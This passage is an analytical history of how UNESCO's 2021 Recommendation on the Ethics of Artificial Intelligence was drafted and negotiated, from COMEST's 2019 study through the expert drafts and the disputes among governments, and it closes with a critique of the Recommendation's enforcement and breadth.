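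COMEST and the Secretariat then point to the growing number of ethical declarations on AI, many of them from 2018. Universities, trade unions and research institutes had all written them, and no framework had worldwide acceptance. This is a good reason not to add another list, but it doesn't settle whether UNESCO should write a Declaration or a Recommendation, because a UNESCO Declaration, unlike the existing ones, would have had the agreement of governments.

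The stronger premise is that a Recommendation does more than list principles. It can help states decide where to intervene in education, science and culture, and states can learn from one another's reports. This is an advantage over a Declaration, but its size depends on whether states report honestly and change anything as a result. The Secretariat offered no evidence on either point from UNESCO's earlier recommendations.

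Finally, the Secretariat argues that a non-binding text is more flexible and suits a complicated subject. That is true, but a Declaration isn't binding either, so this is only an argument against a convention, an option the Secretariat discusses very little. It also says that the reports COMEST had reviewed all concluded that a non-binding Recommendation was desirable and urgent. This is hard to believe, since they include some from France, Britain and the United States that dealt largely with national policy.

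A Recommendation's effect therefore depends mostly on the reporting procedure. With it, a Recommendation was a sensible choice for an organisation that wanted results within two years and had little chance of getting a treaty.

### From the Paris conference to the resolution

On 4 March 2019, six days after the date on the study, UNESCO and the Japanese government held a conference in Paris on principles for AI. Azoulay told the participants that "the time is more than ripe" to define ethical principles. She presented COMEST's study as a basis for the work, according to the press release in Electronic Design's *Participants at Global UNESCO Conference on artificial intelligence urge rights-based governance* (2019).

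The press release describes a clear consensus on human-centred governance, which nobody at such a conference was likely to oppose, but participants still disagreed. Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond, a senior United Nations official, warned against the fashion for non-binding agreements because "we cannot rely on everyone to be good". His warning applies directly to the instrument COMEST had just proposed. Digital Watch's *Principles for AI* (2019) also records that Katsumi Emura, technology chief of the Japanese company NEC, considered AI itself neutral and thought the ethical questions lay in its design. COMEST and the Secretariat started from the opposite view, that AI is never neutral.

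The Executive Board took up the proposal in April. According to UNESCO's record of the discussion, members welcomed the study and agreed that it was time to begin a Recommendation. They asked for enough face-to-face meetings between government experts and a strong role for African and other developing countries. They also wanted to avoid duplicating other organisations' work, so they asked Azoulay to report on that work at their next session. The Secretariat had suggested that donors could cover part of the cost of drafting, but many members wanted UNESCO's regular budget to pay for it because setting norms is one of the organisation's basic duties. Japan later helped to pay for the work.

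The Board also changed the emphasis. COMEST had asked that AI not create a new digital divide. The Board's decision refers to transferring AI technology to developing countries, training people there and giving them access to data, which would cost richer states and companies much more. The Board also wanted a process open to companies and civil society but "clearly intergovernmental", so governments would make the final decisions.

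Other parts of UNESCO were publishing on AI in the same months. In May 2019, a conference that UNESCO held with the Chinese government adopted the Beijing Consensus, which sets out how governments should use AI in education and calls for human contact between teachers and pupils to remain central. *I'd Blush If I Could*, a report on women's digital skills by UNESCO and the EQUALS partnership, criticised voice assistants with female voices and submissive manners. Its title was Siri's reply to a sexist insult. UNESCO's *Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* (2019) examined AI's effects on free expression, privacy and journalism, using principles for the internet that member states had endorsed in 2015. Passages on schools, women or privacy in the later Recommendation may therefore have come from these texts rather than from COMEST.

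The General Conference made its decision in November 2019, on the 26th according to Digital Policy Alert's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. In resolution 40 C/37, quoted in UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the conference judged it "timely and relevant" to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres congratulated UNESCO on taking up the task, according to IFACCA's *Major progress in UNESCO’s development of a global normative instrument* (2020). COMEST had finished its study only nine months earlier, whereas its proposal for a climate declaration had waited for years. Azoulay now had until the next General Conference, in late 2021, to produce a text that governments would accept.

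## How experts and governments wrote the 2021 Recommendation

In March 2020 Azoulay appointed 24 independent experts, from every region of UNESCO, to draft the Recommendation. Because of the pandemic, this Ad Hoc Expert Group did all its work online. The experts had about six weeks to write a first version. They revised it after a public consultation, and governments then went through the text paragraph by paragraph in 2021.

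### The experts and their starting point

The expert group was formally separate from COMEST, but three of its six elected officers, listed in UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, had ties to the commission. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, the chair, was a COMEST member for 2020–2023, according to IAEA's *Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem*. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a vice-chair, chaired COMEST at the time and had helped to coordinate its 2019 study. Sang Wook Yi, the rapporteur, had belonged to the study's working group.

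The Secretariat also gave the whole group a working document of 10 April, UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), with a table that lists COMEST's twelve principles as a "baseline" and similar principles from other organisations beneath them. The experts were free to rework this material or start again. The Secretariat suggested placing three basic values above the principles: human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. It warned that finding principles would be easier than making them work.

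One of its bolder ideas was that companies could hire ethics officers with the power to veto projects. The adopted text drops the veto and recommends only that governments encourage companies "to consider adding" an ethics officer.

### Two drafts in 2020

The experts finished their first version in early May, before the public consultation began. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) has six values and twelve principles. The experts had changed much of COMEST's list of twelve, adding privacy, proportionality, and safety and security, and leaving out democracy.

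That consultation ran from June to August. More than 800 people and organisations responded online, and about 1,000 people took part in regional meetings and workshops. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group on the Ethics* describes a joint contribution sent by United Nations agencies. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts the total at more than 50,000 comments. The experts started on them in mid-August and finished the new draft on 7 September. There were over 2,000 comments per expert, so they are unlikely to have weighed every one.

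The September draft has the four values and ten principles that form the core of the final text. The experts merged human dignity with human rights. They also stopped treating trustworthiness as a value and described it as a result of applying the rest.

In May the experts had written that transparency does not usually include sharing code or datasets, but in September they wrote that it may require this where they foresaw serious harm to human rights. Governments kept the idea, though Singapore reasonably objected that nobody had specified who should receive the code or data, a gap that COMEST's transparency principle had also left. Under a later chapter on data, governments should at least protect health and criminal records, such as those used by the child-protection software around Pittsburgh.

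A passage about extreme risks became weaker. The May version called for continuous research on the safety of "long-term AI" to avoid "catastrophic harms". The adopted passage still calls for research on safety and security risks, but it omits both phrases.

### Governments take over the text

Forty-eight member states and two observers sent written comments by the end of 2020, and the Secretariat spent January and February working them into the draft. According to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021), the new version went to all member states in March, before government experts met in April and June.

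About 300 participants represented 102 member states and observers at this meeting. In the five days in April, delegates covered only about 25 of the 141 numbered paragraphs and left several of those open. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, persuaded them to discuss only substantive amendments that were very important to their countries.

Delegates then held twelve days of informal consultations in June, where they dealt with more than 300 amendments in just over 40 hours. They spent about eight minutes on each amendment on average, but argued over a few paragraphs for hours. From 21 to 25 June, the formal meeting approved most of the results one by one. The General Conference adopted the text on 23 November 2021.

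UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is stricter than the September draft in some places. It adds that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or "social scoring" (rating people on their general behaviour). It also adds protection for whistle-blowers and says developers should test systems that may threaten human rights before selling them.

In other places the Recommendation is weaker. The experts had listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises, but the adopted list has "dual use", a milder term for technology with both civilian and military purposes. COMEST had objected in 2017 to any machine that decides to kill. The closest equivalent in the Recommendation is a statement that, as a rule, people should not cede life and death decisions to AI.

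The September draft also gave people a "right to be aware" that an algorithm was behind a decision. In the final Recommendation, they "should be fully informed". UNESCO's rapporteur, Immolatrix Geingos of Namibia, explains that some governments did not want to recognise rights beyond those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Delegates agreed to keep calling privacy a right but to drop the word "right" for access to information. It isn't clear whether most of the other changes came from the Secretariat's revision in early 2021 or from the negotiations.

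### Four disputes

Geingos usually names a country when that country asked her to record its position. Russia and Iran often asked, so they may look more isolated in her report than they were in the meeting.

Both countries objected to paragraph 65, under which governments should take account of religion and local custom but give precedence to human rights. They wanted to delete the wording that gave human rights precedence, and Russia also wanted to delete the reference to customs and traditions. The other delegates regarded the sentence as a delicate compromise and kept it. A government may therefore ask for a chatbot that respects local religious feeling, but it can't cite custom to defend software that screens women out of jobs.

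Russia also opposed the term "gender diversity" because not every country recognises the concept. It proposed "gender equality", or adding boys and men to a passage that concentrates on women and girls. Delegates kept the original wording. But the list of grounds on which people should not face discrimination did change. The experts had included sexual orientation and gender identity. The list that governments approved omits both and adds race, colour and descent. It ends with "any other grounds", which ought to cover sexual orientation and gender identity, but a government can cite their omission to argue otherwise.

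Delegates broadly agreed that AI systems should not have legal personality. The adopted text says this, and adds that responsibility must always lie with people or existing legal entities. Japan wanted to leave the question open because it might matter in the future and there was no international consensus on it. The other delegates kept the sentence to protect human oversight. There is also a practical reason for it, since if an AI system could be liable in its own right, a company might leave injured customers to sue software that has no assets to pay them.

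In the last dispute, Russia asked to add, at the start of the text, that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis". Several delegations thought this was already obvious, but they accepted it. The phrase has no legal effect, since no UNESCO recommendation is binding. But when delegates turned to the paragraph on businesses, they decided not to weaken it much, partly because they had just made explicit that the Recommendation was voluntary.

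### The United States

The United States, home to many of the largest AI companies, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It attended the 2021 meeting as a non-member observer, as did the Holy See. Observers could speak, but only member states could decide on the text.

The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, more than a year and a half after the Recommendation was adopted. Recommendations do not need ratification, so Washington did not have to decide separately on this one. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again on 31 December 2026. After that, American companies will still have to follow any rules based on the Recommendation in the countries where they do business, but UNESCO will no longer be able to ask the US government to report as a member state.

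### What became of COMEST's principles

Most of COMEST's twelve principles are recognisable in the final text, though few kept both their name and their meaning.

| COMEST in 2019 | The Recommendation in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | A value, together with human dignity | Kept and raised to a value |
| Inclusiveness | A value, with diversity; also a principle of fairness and non-discrimination | Kept and expanded |
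| Flourishing | Quality of life, under the value of human rights and dignity | Merged |
| Autonomy | Human oversight and determination | Kept, but less strict |
| Explainability | Transparency and explainability | Merged |
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Merged |
| Awareness and literacy | Awareness and literacy | Kept |
| Responsibility | Responsibility and accountability | Merged |
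| Accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Merged |
| Democracy | Mentioned in other provisions | Dropped as a principle |
| Good governance | Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance and collaboration | Changed |
| Sustainability | Sustainability; also a value of environment and ecosystem flourishing | Kept and expanded |
| No equivalent | Proportionality and do no harm | Added |
| No equivalent | Safety and security | Added |
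| No equivalent | Right to privacy and data protection | Added |
| No equivalent | A value of peaceful, just and interconnected societies | Added |

The experts fixed several weaknesses in COMEST's list. They replaced the requirement for constant human control with a rule that people may hand over control in limited contexts but remain responsible. This rule allows a car's automatic emergency brakes. Responsibility now includes legal liability, which each party bears according to its role. A family harmed by a bad risk score would still have to find out whether the county, the software's designers or both were liable.

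The final text also has a method for handling conflicts between principles, which COMEST had not offered. Under it, officials should assess the particular case, and any limit on a human right must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. This works when a human right is at stake, but it is less help to a government choosing between, say, a more accurate model and one that uses less electricity.

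The sources of the additions are harder to trace. Privacy and doing no harm both appeared in COMEST's 2017 report on robots, but the working document also cited a United Nations roundtable that listed privacy, safety and security. After the United Kingdom asked where the passage on the new value of peaceful societies came from, Geingos explained that it draws on ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people.

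Paragraph 3 of the Recommendation cites COMEST's study as the source for exploring what AI means for education, science, culture and communication. The experts included this reference in their first version, and it stayed in through every revision. COMEST had also paid attention to Africa, and the May version named the continent in its preamble, but by September the experts had replaced the names of regions with categories such as least developed countries. Near the end of the negotiations, delegates deleted a long list of organisations that would help to promote the Recommendation, but kept COMEST and the two bioethics committees.

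### Impact assessments and reports

COMEST had wanted practical tools for assessing AI and regular reports from governments. The Secretariat turned the first idea into a proposal for ethical impact assessment, modelled partly on the studies that authorities carry out before they approve a new road or factory. Officials would first ask whether to use AI for a task at all, and then which kind, because a method that needs less data, or no AI, would sometimes be better.

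In May 2020 the experts used "impact assessment" mainly as a heading for policies on jobs, the economy and culture. By September they had made ethical impact assessment the first area of policy action, and it remained first in the adopted text. Under that text, governments should set up a procedure, especially for public authorities, to predict an AI system's effects on rights, work and the environment. The assessment should include outside review and public participation, and monitoring should continue while the system is in use.

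The county would have had to ask early on how the Pittsburgh software's risk scores would affect poor families. Outside reviewers might then have noticed that the software's records included drug treatment from public providers but not from private clinics. If officials concluded that the tool would violate the state's human rights obligations, they should prohibit its use. Otherwise, they could publish a critical assessment and keep using it.

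Russia thought the assessments should be available only on request and that UNESCO should not evaluate states. Many delegations disagreed, pointing out that the text already limited UNESCO's help to "interested" member states. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge, said the organisation's role was to support governments.

The Recommendation is weaker on state reporting. The Secretariat had expected governments to report to UNESCO about every four years. The chapter on monitoring tells them to evaluate their own policies but sets no timetable for such reports, which depend on UNESCO's general procedures. The ten principles do not include COMEST's more specific demand that governments regularly report on AI in policing, intelligence and security. A separate provision asks for independent oversight of sensitive systems, including those the police use.

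### Criticism and use

The Recommendation has no enforcement mechanism. The adopted text includes no penalties or complaints procedure, so a person whose government ignores it has no recourse under the Recommendation itself. The Secretariat had raised this problem in April 2020, when it told the experts to keep in mind the question "What if recommendations are not applied?" Ramos's answer in 2021 was that UNESCO had a strong record of helping willing states apply earlier instruments. A state can also turn the provisions into national law, which courts can enforce, but both routes depend on governments that already want to act.

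The text is also very broad, with eleven policy areas that range from carbon emissions to toy robots. The Secretariat had wanted something short and sketched an outline of 45 paragraphs, about a third of the final number. Some provisions are easy to check, such as the one that users should be able to tell whether they are dealing with an AI system and ask for a human instead, but it is hard to see how any official could check for "an organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity".

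The Recommendation's breadth has had some advantages, though. A year before the release of ChatGPT, governments agreed that they should study whether AI contributes to depression, isolation and addiction, and write guidelines for companion robots and chatbots. A shorter list of principles would probably have omitted both.

UNESCO addresses the problem of breadth mainly through the readiness assessment, which helps a government find where its laws, skills and infrastructure fall short. UNESCO published its methods for readiness and ethical impact assessments in 2023, and dozens of countries have since begun readiness assessments. In 2025 governments, companies and researchers reviewed progress at a forum in Bangkok, the third of its kind, according to IE University's *Theodore Lechterman leads discussion on AI in Scientific Research*.

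This is evidence of interest, but not yet of compliance. Governments volunteer for readiness assessments, and a government that completes one may still buy a biased system later. The first state reports were due around the end of 2025 on the usual four-year schedule, but governments write those themselves. Published impact assessments of particular systems would be better evidence, especially if officials changed or abandoned a system because of the findings.
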